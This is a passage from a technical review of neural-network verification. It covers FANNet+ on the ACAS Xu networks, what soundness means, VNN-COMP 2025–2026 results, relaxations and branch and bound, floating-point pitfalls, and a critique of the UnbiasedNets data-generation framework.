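| 3 | 42 proved, 3 violated | 42 proved, 3 violated | 3 violated, 2 with nothing found, 40 timeouts |
| 4 | 42 proved, 3 violated | 42 proved, 3 violated | 4 violated, 31 with nothing found, 10 timeouts |

FANNet+ found violations of property 2 in 34 networks, as many as Marabou, including three on which Marabou timed out. However, it timed out on six networks for which Reluplex reported a violation of the property. This contradicts the claim by Naseer and colleagues that FANNet+ found a counterexample within the time limit whenever one of the other tools did.

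The three violations of property 3, and three of the four violations of property 4, are on networks 1_7, 1_8 and 1_9. Katz and colleagues deliberately excluded these networks from both properties, so these violations are correct results but do not contradict the properties as originally defined.

FANNet+ never returned a proof. On property 1, which Marabou proved for 28 networks, it always timed out. Naseer and colleagues counted a whole property as timed out if the search of even one line timed out. The timeouts are still surprising, because searching a line is much easier than searching the whole box. When only one input varies, the graph of each score is made of straight pieces, and a program can follow it from one bend to the next. The difficulty probably lay in how FANNet+ formulated the problem for its model checker, as it did for FANNet on the medical networks.

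### What FANNet+ means by "sound"

Random input segmentation checks a property along lines that lie inside the box the property describes, so any violation it finds is a real one. Naseer and colleagues call the method sound for this reason. In the standard sense, a method is sound if every property it proves actually holds. Random input segmentation doesn't guarantee this, because a property can hold on all 352 lines and fail between them.

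If a method checks only a subset of the outputs a network can produce, any violation it finds is real. Many verifiers instead compute a set that contains every possible output and may contain others. If that set contains no violation, the network can't produce one, but a violation in the set may be a false alarm. Naseer and colleagues call a method sound if every violation it finds is real, so running the network once on a random input would also count as sound.

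When FANNet+ finishes every line without finding a violation, it returns "no counterexample found" instead of UNSAT, so it doesn't claim a proof. Naseer and colleagues state that the method is incomplete, but add that, unlike the incompleteness of other tools, this causes no false alarms. However, a verifier that sometimes raises false alarms can still prove a property, which random segmentation can't do. FANNet+ therefore gives no guarantee for the 31 networks on which it found no violation of property 4, although the other two tools proved the property for all of them.

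### The disputed counterexample on network 2_2

The fourth violation of property 4 is on network 2_2, where both Reluplex and Marabou returned UNSAT. Katz and colleagues had also proved the property for this network in 2017. Naseer and colleagues confirmed the counterexample with Maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, so they conclude that FANNet+ was right and the other tools were wrong.

The printed counterexample has a distance of 1,600 feet, an angle of 3 radians, a relative heading of 0, an own speed of 1,100 feet per second and an intruder speed of 720. As printed, it does not violate property 4, which covers only angles between −0.06 and 0.06. At 3 radians, or about 172 degrees, the intruder is almost directly behind and flying the same way but more slowly, so the two aircraft are moving apart and "clear of conflict" is a sensible answer. Running the network on this input would confirm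 the scores but would not show whether the input is in the region the property covers.

Naseer and colleagues state the property with the same ranges as Katz and colleagues, so the written property does not explain the disagreement. They may have encoded the property incorrectly for FANNet+, or only printed the result incorrectly. All five values are whole numbers, which random draws from continuous ranges would almost never produce. The model may have stored angles in hundredths of a radian, in which case "3" would mean 0.03 and the input would be inside the region.

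Both of the other tools would then have returned a false proof. This is possible in principle, because Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, which does not guarantee soundness. Anyone with a copy of the network could settle the question by running it once with the angle set to 0.03. Without that check, the printed counterexample is not a reason to distrust the two proofs.

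The annual verification competition now guards against this kind of confusion. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. In 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample only if its input lay exactly within the stated limits.

### Splitting the box without leaving gaps

Dividing the input ranges can also produce a proof, provided that the pieces cover the whole box and every input can vary within each piece. The verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole box. If it can't, it cuts the box into smaller ones and tries each of them, cutting again where necessary. Proving the property on every piece proves it for the whole box. If the verifier finds a violation in any piece, it has disproved the property and can stop.

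The small classifier shows why smaller pieces help. With noise of 0.3, the method that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity returned "unknown", although the network was robust. If we cut the square of allowed inputs into four equal squares, the same method proves the network robust on one of them. Cutting each of the other three into four gives 12 smaller squares, and the method proves robustness on 11. Cutting the last one into four lets it prove robustness on all four pieces. The 16 proved squares cover the original one, so the network is robust throughout it. The method succeeds on smaller squares because its estimates become more accurate as the ranges narrow.

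The segments that Naseer and colleagues chose for property 1 could have served the same purpose. They divide the box into 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 192 smaller boxes, fewer than the 352 lines that FANNet+ searched. Each box would be harder to check than a line, because five inputs vary at once. But if a verifier proved 190 of the boxes and timed out on two, the analyst would know exactly where the guarantee is missing. Searching the lines gives no guarantee for any part of the box that has volume.

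### ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition

Current verifiers solve this whole set of problems quickly. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. They covered properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. A fourth, CORA, solved 184. PyRAT can split small problems on their inputs, and CORA splits on inputs and neurons together.

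Judging by the order of the published run times, the first 45 questions are property 1 on each network. PyRAT proved every one in under three seconds, on much more powerful hardware than Katz and colleagues or Naseer and colleagues used. FANNet+ therefore timed out on property 1 because of the tool's limits rather than the difficulty of the problem.

The same ordering suggests that nine tools proved property 2 on network 1_7, where Reluplex had earlier reported a violation in the comparison by Naseer and colleagues. Reluplex was probably wrong or checked a slightly different property.

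The results of two simpler entrants suggest how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then computes bounds for the whole box without splitting it. It proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold, and apparently none of the 45 cases of property 1. SobolBox relies on sampling. It uses far more points than FANNet+ did, and an optimiser that searches near the most extreme outputs. It found 42 of the 47 violations, returned UNSAT 115 times and received no penalty on this benchmark. Its developer still describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true output range may be wider than the range it found.

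Splitting the input ranges works well here because there are only five inputs. Halving every range once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and doing so three times gives 32,768. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, so halving each range just once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a 925-digit number.

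## Image classifiers: why large noise also defeats verifiers that do not enumerate it

A photograph has too many inputs for a verifier to split their ranges, and too many noise patterns to list. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph may shift by up to eight brightness steps, the number of patterns has 3,780 digits. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore do what FANNet+ does and set a lower and an upper limit on each value instead of listing the noise patterns. Large noise still defeats these verifiers, because more of the network's ReLU neurons could then be either on or off.

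### When noise makes a neuron unstable

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum to its ReLU. Take a neuron in the first hidden layer. Let c be its sum at the seed input, and let W be the total of its weights, all counted as positive. If every input can move by up to r, the sum rises most when each input moves in the direction that increases it, which adds r × W. Moving every input the other way subtracts the same amount. The sum therefore ranges from c − rW to c + rW, and the ReLU is unstable when zero lies inside that range:

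*|c| < r × W*

Each neuron in the first layer is thus stable at noise below its own threshold, |c| / W, and unstable at all noise above it.

A neuron that takes a whole CIFAR-10 image as input has 3,072 weights. If their average absolute value is 0.02, W is about 61. Noise of 1/255 can then change the neuron's sum by up to 0.24, and noise of 8/255 can change it by up to 1.9. Every such neuron whose sum at the seed has an absolute value between 0.24 and 1.9 is stable at the lower noise level and unstable at the higher one.

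The same test works in later layers, but there the verifier has only estimated limits on the values from the previous layer. These estimates tend to loosen from layer to layer, so a verifier may have to treat a neuron as unstable even though no allowed input would switch it.

One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, makes problems harder only by increasing the number of unstable neurons. Ladner and colleagues explain that it rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, leaving the answers and the allowed noise unchanged. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the benchmark's 220 problems that year. In the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN solved all 120.

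### A two-pixel image

Suppose an image has just two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a network decides whether the image is plain grey. It has four hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.1), which is on if the image is too bright
- h₂ = ReLU(0.8 − x₁ − x₂), which is on if the image is too dark
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.4), which is on if the left pixel is much brighter
- h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.6), which is on if the right pixel is much brighter

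"Plain grey" leads the other class by 0.75 − h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄. At the seed (0.5, 0.5), the sums inside the ReLUs are −0.1, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, so all four neurons are off and the lead is 0.75. W is 2 for each neuron, so the neurons become unstable when the noise exceeds 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively.

The table gives the lowest lead that any allowed noise can produce. The last two columns give the lower limits that two approximate methods, explained below, can prove. A method proves robustness if its limit is above zero.

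| Noise r | Unstable neurons | On/off patterns | True lowest lead | Limit from intervals | Limit from triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.12 | 2 | up to 4 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 3 | up to 8 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 4 | up to 16 | 0.15 | −0.75 | −0.10 |
| 0.45 | 4 | up to 16 | −0.05 | −1.55 | −0.50 |

The seed's true tolerance is 0.425, where the two classes tie at the brightest corner of the allowed square.

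At noise of 0.35, only 7 of the 16 patterns are possible, partly because an image cannot be too bright and too dark at once. The verifier still has to rule out the other 9.

### What approximate methods lose

Approximate methods do not enumerate the patterns. They replace each unstable ReLU with a relaxation, a simpler constraint that allows every value the real neuron can take and some it can't. Any property that holds for the relaxed network also holds for the real one, so the method is sound.

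The interval method from the first section tracks only lowest and highest values. At noise of 0.25, h₁ can reach 0.4, h₂ 0.3 and h₃ 0.1. The method subtracts all three from 0.75 and gets −0.05, although h₁ and h₂ are never on together.

The triangle relaxation keeps more information. Let z be the sum inside a ReLU, with a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from l to zero and then rises at a slope of 1 until it reaches the height u. A straight line from the start of this graph to its end lies above it everywhere in between:

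*ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)*

This line and the two parts of the graph form a triangle. The relaxed neuron may take any value inside the triangle, so the error is at most the height of the line above the graph. To the left of zero, the ReLU is 0 and the line is rising, so the gap widens towards zero. To the right, the ReLU rises faster than the line, so the gap narrows. It is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals:

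*−lu / (u − l)*

For a neuron in the first layer, l is c − rW and u is c + rW. Substituting these gives a largest gap of:

*rW/2 − c²/(2rW)*

The gap is zero at the neuron's threshold. As r increases beyond that point, the gap at first grows as fast as rW, then gradually slows to half that rate. For h₁, it is 0.10 at noise of 0.12 and 0.34 at noise of 0.35. Larger noise therefore gives more neurons a gap and makes each gap wider. In a deeper network, the errors also loosen the limits for the next layer, which widens the triangles there.

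At noise of 0.35, the triangles give a lower bound of −0.10 on the lead. The true minimum is 0.15, so the network is robust, but the method can only return "unknown" because its bound does not rule out a negative lead.

Fast tools simplify the triangle further by replacing its two lower edges with a single line, so each neuron has one linear limit above and one below. A graphics processor can compute these limits quickly, even for a large network. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts step by step to get the tightest result it can.

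### Exact methods and their cost

Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable neuron exactly. It adds a variable d that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and describes the neuron's output h with four conditions:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × d
- h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d is 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z. If d is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions describe exactly the triangle. The triangle relaxation is thus the same problem without the requirement that each neuron be either on or off, and that requirement is what makes the problem hard.

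A stable neuron needs no on/off variable, so tighter limits make the problem smaller. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the mixed-integer verifier that Tjeng and colleagues posted in 2017 and published in 2019 first runs sound methods that need less computation to reduce the number of these variables. α,β-CROWN computes tight limits with its own method, then still uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

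The leading tools mostly use branch and bound, which combines approximation with splitting. Whenever the relaxation fails, the verifier splits the problem in two on an unstable neuron, rather than on an input range as for ACAS Xu. The neuron is on in one subproblem and off in the other, so it is linear in each and its relaxation has no gap.

One split, on h₁, is enough to verify the two-pixel network at noise of 0.35. If h₁ is on, the image is bright, which rules out h₂ and h₄. The triangle for h₃ then gives a lead of at least 0.05. If h₁ is off, the triangles for the other three neurons also give a lead of at least 0.05. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the network is robust.

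Larger problems can require a huge number of splits. Splitting on 30 neurons in every branch would give a verifier about a billion subproblems.

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) looked for a better order in which to solve these problems. Their tool, Oliva, first pursues the half in which the relaxed network violates the property by more. In their worked example, Oliva finds a counterexample in five runs of the relaxation, while ordinary branch and bound needs seven. In tests on 690 verification problems with five networks, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10.

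The gains were largest when a counterexample existed. This makes sense because a search can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof must cover every branch, whatever the order. A better order therefore does little to help an analyst prove robustness at a high noise level.

### Which noise levels are hard

Verification is hardest when the noise is near the true tolerance, and becomes easier again above it. On the two-pixel network, intervals prove robustness for noise up to about 0.24 and triangles up to about 0.325. Between 0.325 and the true tolerance of 0.425, the verifier has to split. At higher noise levels, running the network once on the brightest corner gives a counterexample. Any search for the exact tolerance therefore has to test noise levels in the hard range.

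The competition's traffic-sign benchmark comes closest to testing this on real networks. It uses three networks with three images each, and tests every image at noise of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 cases. The published results don't separate the noise levels, but since only two cases lack a counterexample, at least seven of the nine images must have one at noise of 1. Their tolerance is therefore below a single step.

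In 2026, the tool found 36 counterexamples and left nine questions open. No tool proved robustness for any image at any level in either year. These networks are also unusual because they replace ReLUs with functions that jump between −1 and +1. The benchmark shows that questions about large noise can be easy to settle when the network is fragile, but it provides little evidence about networks that can withstand large noise.

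Timeout rates from different networks don't show whether larger noise is easier to verify. On the narrower CIFAR-10 network from the first section, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.58% of images at noise of 2/255. On its counterpart at 8/255, the tool timed out on only 1.34%, but each network was trained to be provably robust at its own noise level. Training for the higher level probably left fewer neurons unstable. It also reduced accuracy without noise from 83.54% to 57.19%, and the share of images with a proof from 66.04% to 35.49%.

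The number of noisy inputs matters as much as the amount of noise. In one benchmark from Collins Aerospace, networks with 400 to 800 inputs predict how long an aircraft component will last. The benchmark's robustness questions allow noise of 5% to 40%, but only on 2 to 16 of the inputs. Seven tools solved all 62 questions in the benchmark, including some about other properties. This fits the condition for instability, because W includes only the weights of the noisy inputs. Noise of 40% on a few inputs can therefore leave fewer neurons unstable than one brightness step on every pixel.

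### What the competition's solved rate measures

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the competition's regular track, but its success rate varied widely by type of network. It solved every question about two small text classifiers with 30 inputs each, which made up about a third of the total. Of the 209 questions it did not solve, 200 concern image classifiers.

The table gives its results on seven sets of image questions, along with what Ladner and colleagues report about the noise and the choice of questions.

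| Question set | Noise and choice of questions | Proved | Violated | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 1/255, without easy proofs or easily found counterexamples | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Without easy proofs | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | Similar to CIFAR-100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Provably trained classifiers | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255, chosen by earlier run time | 27 | 11 | 22 |
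| Traffic signs | 1 to 15, random images | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | One pixel up to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show how much a solved rate depends on the question. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, so verifiers can sometimes handle large networks. The tool solved 99% of the MetaRoom questions, but these typically involve camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a robot's camera moves in normal use.

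People who propose benchmarks also choose the noise with the tools in mind. The developers of a power-grid benchmark adjusted the noise according to whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. For the provably trained classifiers, Konstantin Kaulen used α,β-CROWN's run times from the 1,000-second trial in the first section to pick ten questions for each network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three that timed out. This set is good for comparing tools, but the share of questions they solve partly reflects the mix he chose. The competition also limits each benchmark to six hours in total, which leaves 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 question.

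A high solved rate therefore shows that current tools settle most questions near the noise levels that proposers selected. These levels are low for ordinary images, because 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. The rate does not measure how many of the same images the tools could settle at 10% or 20%.

The results show how much branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, which uses relaxations without splitting, proved 544 properties in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It proved none on CIFAR-100, which is unsurprising because the proposers had removed the images that a simple relaxation could handle. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

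Progress on the image questions has been uneven. From 2025 to 2026, the number of questions α,β-CROWN solved rose from 129 to 160 on CIFAR-100 but only from 175 to 177 on TinyImageNet, and it fell from 125 to 123 on the vision transformers. Small changes are weak evidence of progress or decline because the organisers may have drawn different images each year.

If one verifier times out, another is worth trying. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best tools complement each other. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many questions that the other could not.

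### Planted counterexamples

Small noise makes a proof easier to find, but the verifier that finds it may still have bugs. SoundnessBench, introduced in the first section, tests for such bugs with planted counterexamples. To plant one, Zhou and colleagues take an input and a slightly shifted copy within the allowed noise, then train the network to misclassify the copy while resisting attacks everywhere else.

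Zhou and colleagues make the wrong class score only slightly higher than the correct one at each planted counterexample, because a larger margin would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find. The benchmark also includes inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

The 2025 competition included 50 properties of this kind, all with a counterexample. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18, but neither lost points for this in the main scoring. Kaulen and colleagues also published a second scoring, which accepted a counterexample if it missed the boundary by no more than a millionth. There, NeuralSAT's total of incorrect results rose by 12 and CORA's by 18. Most likely, the counterexamples were so close to the boundary that some no longer counted when the organisers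 ran them on a different machine.

A similar case occurred on the CIFAR-100 benchmark that year. The tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 29 as violated, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 properties. NNV still ranked first on this benchmark under the main scoring, but it ranked last under the second scoring, which counted 19 of its proofs as incorrect. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain the errors if the tool used that method here.

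In 2026, the organisers used 60 SoundnessBench questions, only some of which had planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations, proved 14 properties and gave one incorrect result, its only one in the regular track. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on these questions. Vibecheck gave none in the entire regular track. Its developers built it in two months, mostly by directing Anthropic's Claude.

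Without planted counterexamples, a false proof can easily go unnoticed. In 2026 the tool ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved, 77 more than the runner-up. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so no known counterexample contradicts these results. However, Marabou's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2023 turned out to be unsound, and the organisers counted ten incorrect results for ACT on other benchmarks. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, its score is weak evidence that all these networks are robust on these images.

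### The network that runs and the network in the proof

A proof by a bug-free verifier can still fail for the network that a device runs, because of the rounding mentioned in the first section. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so its results depend on the precision and on the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues illustrate this with two sums. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold. In double precision, it gives 1. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0 even in double precision, depending on how the computer rounds, but it gives 1 if the computer subtracts before adding the 1. Graphics processors often divide a sum among many units that finish in varying order, so the same network can produce slightly different scores for the same image on two runs.

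Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's proofs hold for the exact network, from practical soundness, where they hold for the network as deployed. They proved that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because it would still be analyzing a different network from the deployed one.

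For an ordinary network, the difference matters mainly when two classes are almost tied. On the two-pixel image at noise of 0.35, the lowest lead is 0.15, and rounding errors of about a ten-millionth cannot reverse that. An analyst can guard against ordinary rounding by requiring the verifier to prove a lead larger than the worst rounding error, instead of one merely above zero. This slightly lowers the largest noise level at which the proof succeeds.

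A deliberately manipulated network is more dangerous. Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested by building networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their answers when they detect a certain precision or order of operations. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as one solution, since its rounding errors have a known limit. Otherwise, the verifier must account for every order of operations the hardware might use, which they argue is significantly harder to compute.

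In 2026, the competition's organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the network's output there missed the boundary by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the counterexample could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring repeatable but does not settle which answer is right for an input so close to the boundary.

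## UnbiasedNets: setting an unknown tolerance to zero and using observed feature ranges

When no tool can determine how much noise a network withstands, an analyst who needs a figure has to assume one. UnbiasedNets sets the tolerance to zero and takes its input limits from the smallest and largest values in the training data. It is meant to create extra training data, where limits that are too narrow do little harm. A proof that uses the same limits may not cover some inputs that the network will receive in use.

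### Classes that differ in robustness

A network has robustness bias if it withstands more noise on some classes than on others. For example, noise made the leukaemia classifier mistake AML for ALL, but never ALL for AML. Ordinary test scores don't reveal this bias, since a network may classify both types well until noise disturbs the readings.

Naseer tried to remedy this by deleting randomly chosen ALL samples until both classes had equal numbers, but the resulting networks were still not equally robust for both. Her two experiments gave different results. In one, the networks still misclassified AML more often than ALL. In the other, ten networks handled both types about equally well at low noise, but at higher noise they began to misclassify ALL while almost always classifying AML correctly. Deletion left only 11 samples of each type, so the results may have depended heavily on which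 ones remained.

The same is true of much larger datasets. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) estimated how much noise each class provably withstands on average in 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers. CIFAR-10 has the same number of photographs in each of its ten classes, yet "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the classifiers. The more robust classifiers also tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. Shah and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from the images rather than the training. However, all 17 classifiers had been trained in some way against adversarial noise, and earlier studies found that such training widens the gaps between classes.

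The 2023 paper on UnbiasedNets therefore defines balance by density rather than number of samples. It calls a dataset balanced if every class has about the same number of samples per unit of volume in the region that the class can occupy. A class with more varied inputs then needs more samples. With five genes, if one class's readings span twice the range of another's on every gene, it fills 2⁵ = 32 times the volume and needs 32 times as many samples. Nobody knows exactly which region a class can occupy, so UnbiasedNets estimates it using the noise tolerance.

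### Scoring the bias

The framework measures bias by comparing how often noise causes errors in each class. For class i, let Rᵢ be the number of misclassified inputs divided by the number of correctly classified ones. The bias score is:

*the largest value, over all classes i, of |Rᵢ − the average R of the other classes|*

Suppose noise makes a network misclassify 2 of the 20 inputs in one class and 3 of the 12 in another. The two ratios are 2/18 = 0.11 and 3/9 = 0.33, so the score is 0.22.

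A score of zero means only that the classes are equally robust. A network that fails on half the inputs of every class also scores zero. The ratio rises steeply, from 1 when half the inputs in a class fail to 9 when 90% do, so one very weak class can dominate the score.

### From a trained network to a new dataset

UnbiasedNets starts with a trained network and its data, and works through seven steps:

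1. **Detect bias.** Add noise to the test inputs, raise it beyond the network's tolerance, collect the counterexamples and calculate the bias score.
2. **Find the feature bounds.** For each class, take the smallest and largest training value of every feature, and widen this range by the noise tolerance.
3. **Tighten overlaps.** Where the ranges of two classes overlap on a feature, cut out the overlap.
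4. **Cluster the features.** Find the features whose values lie closest to a central value, and trim their ranges further to exclude outliers.
5. **Generate inputs.** Draw a random value for each feature from its range. Classes with more errors under noise receive more new inputs.
6. **Remove near-duplicates.** Group the similar inputs of each class into clusters and keep one input from each cluster.
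7. **Check correlations.** Compare how the features vary together in the new inputs and in the original data. If the difference exceeds a set percentage, generate the inputs again.

An engineer then trains a new network on the resulting dataset.

Two of these steps have gaps. In step 5, the number of new inputs for a class depends on its error rate divided by the lowest error rate of any class. In FANNet's leukaemia results, noise never caused an error on the ALL class, so this calculation would divide by zero. The published method has no rule for that case.

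Step 7 can be almost impossible to pass. The generator draws each feature independently, so the features in a large batch for one class will be nearly uncorrelated. If two features of that class have a correlation of 0.8 in the real data and the allowed difference is 10%, their correlation in the batch must be between 0.72 and 0.88. A small batch may meet this requirement by chance, but a large one almost never will.

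### Two reasons for assuming zero

Step 2 needs a noise tolerance, which may not be available. According to Section 4.2.1 of the 2023 paper, UnbiasedNets sets the tolerance to zero and uses the feature extremes without widening them in two situations. In the first, the tolerance is unknown because large noise makes the formal model too big to analyse. In the second, the tolerance is very low, as in the paper's example of an image classifier that may fail when a pixel value changes by just 1. The paper does not specify how low the tolerance has to be. Naseer repeats the rule unchanged in her dissertation.

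Zero is a reasonable approximation in the second situation. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the tolerance is below one step, ignoring it moves each limit by less than one step. In the first situation, zero stands for a quantity that nobody has measured, and the true tolerance could be large. The table shows four search results that an analyst could record as zero:

| Result of the search | What it shows about the tolerance | Recorded value |
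|---|---|---|
| Counterexample at 1% | Below 1% | 0 |
| Proof at 5%, timeouts at every higher level | At least 5% | 0 |
| Proof at 5%, counterexample at 20%, timeouts in between | At least 5% and below 20% | 0 |
| Timeouts at every level | Nothing | 0 |

The 2023 paper has no rule for the partial results in the second and third rows. An analyst who treats them as "unknown" discards a proof. Widening the ranges by the proved 5% would follow the framework's reasoning more closely than using zero.

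Zero is always a correct lower bound on noise tolerance, because no tolerance is negative, but it gives no information about a particular network. An engineer who later reads the zero as a measurement might reject a usable network or buy an unnecessarily precise sensor. Recording the highest noise level the network is proved to withstand and the lowest level with a counterexample would avoid this mistake.

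The direction of the search affects how often an analyst ends up without a proven tolerance. According to Naseer, UnbiasedNets raises the noise step by step, but the diagram beside this description has a box labelled "Decrement Noise", which matches the downward search in FANNet by Naseer and colleagues. Both directions lead to the same tolerance if every check finishes. If some checks time out, an upward search will usually have proved the easier, lower noise levels first, while a downward search may run out of time before it proves anything.

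### What widening by the tolerance assumes

The paper presents step 2 as a theorem. If the values of a feature in some class run from a lowest value l to a highest value u, and the noise tolerance is t, the widened range is:

*from l − t to u + t*

The reasoning is that noise within the tolerance does not change the network's answer, so inputs slightly outside the observed range should still belong to the class.

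The formula moves every limit by the same absolute amount, but the experiments with UnbiasedNets use relative noise, from 1% to 40% of each value. For a gene with readings between 200 and 5,000, a relative tolerance of 11% should widen the range to between 178 and 5,550. Subtracting and adding 11 would instead give 189 to 5,011. A user can fix this mismatch by converting the percentage to an absolute amount separately for each limit.

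A more serious problem is that the tolerance protects only the neighbourhood of each seed input. The widened ranges form a box, which contains every combination of values within them, including combinations far from any seed. Consider a dataset with two features and four inputs:

- Class A has the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).
- Class B has the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Both features of class A range from 0 to 1, so its box is the unit square, which also contains both inputs of class B.

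A network with two ReLUs can classify all four inputs correctly. It calculates the difference between the features as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and outputs class B if the result is above 0.5. Noise of r can change this difference by up to 2r, so the network's tolerance is 0.25. The table compares the box for class A at this tolerance with the box under the zero-tolerance fallback:

| | Tolerance of 0.25 | Tolerance set to zero |
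|---|---|---|
| Range of each feature | −0.25 to 1.25 | 0 to 1 |
| Area of the box | 2.25 | 1 |
| Area protected by the tolerance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of the box that the network puts in class B | 44% | 25% |
| Inputs of class B inside the box | Both | Both |

Setting the tolerance to zero makes the box smaller, but a quarter of the inputs generated for class A would still lie where the network outputs class B, and they would enter the training data with the label A. The assumed tolerance covers only the two recorded inputs, while the box still has an area of 1. No choice of tolerance can remove this error, because it comes from combining separate feature ranges.

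The later steps might not detect the error either. Step 3 has rules for ranges that partly overlap and for one range inside another, but here the ranges are identical. Step 7 would detect a difference if it compared correlations within each class, because the two features of class A always equal each other. If it pooled the classes, it would find no correlation in the original data and almost none in a large random batch. Even checking each class separately would fail if class A occupied all four corners and class B the centre, because the features of class A would then be uncorrelated too.

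With more features, the protected neighbourhoods fill even less of the box. Suppose the tolerance on each of five genes is a tenth of that gene's range in either direction. The neighbourhood of one sample then fills 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of the observed box, and the neighbourhoods of all 11 AML training samples together fill at most 0.35%. The tolerance does not protect even that much, because the framework measures it on test inputs and takes the ranges from training inputs.

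The box is a better estimate when single features separate the classes well. The Iris dataset, which UnbiasedNets also uses, contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. In it, the petals of *Iris setosa* are between 1.0 and 1.9 cm long, and no flower of the other two species has petals shorter than 3.0 cm. So no recorded flower of another species lies inside the box for *setosa*.

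### Cutting out the overlap

Step 3 has two rules. Suppose class i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ on some feature, and class j from lⱼ to uⱼ.

- If class i starts lower and the ranges overlap partly, class i keeps lᵢ to lⱼ and class j keeps uᵢ to uⱼ.
- If the range of class j lies entirely inside that of class i, class j keeps its range and class i keeps the two pieces on either side of it.

The paper illustrates the first rule with a feature whose legal values run from 0 to 10. The observed values run from 2 to 8 for class i and from 7 to 10 for class j. The rule gives 2 to 7 for class i and 8 to 10 for class j, but the paper gives 0 to 7 for class i. This contradicts the theorem, which states that the new range lies inside the old one. It is probably a mistake, although Naseer repeats it in her dissertation. Someone who followed the printed example would draw two sevenths of the values for class i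 from between 0 and 2, where the data contain no input of that class.

The theorem proves only that every value in the shorter range also lies in the longer one, which is true of any part of a range. It does not show that the shorter range contains all the real inputs. Under the zero-tolerance fallback, the ranges are not widened, so each limit is the value of a recorded input. When two ranges overlap partly, the rule therefore excludes at least the highest recorded input of one class and the lowest of the other.

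In the Iris data, the petals of *Iris versicolor* are 3.0 to 5.1 cm long and those of *Iris virginica* are 4.5 to 6.9 cm long. The rule shortens these ranges to 3.0–4.5 cm and 5.1–6.9 cm, which leaves out 14 of the 50 *versicolor* flowers and 9 of the 50 *virginica* flowers. These flowers stay in the training data at this stage, but the framework generates no new ones with similar petals. This reduces the risk of giving a new input the wrong label, but it also leaves the network without new data near the boundary between the two species, where noise is most likely to change its answer.

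### Why caution points in opposite directions

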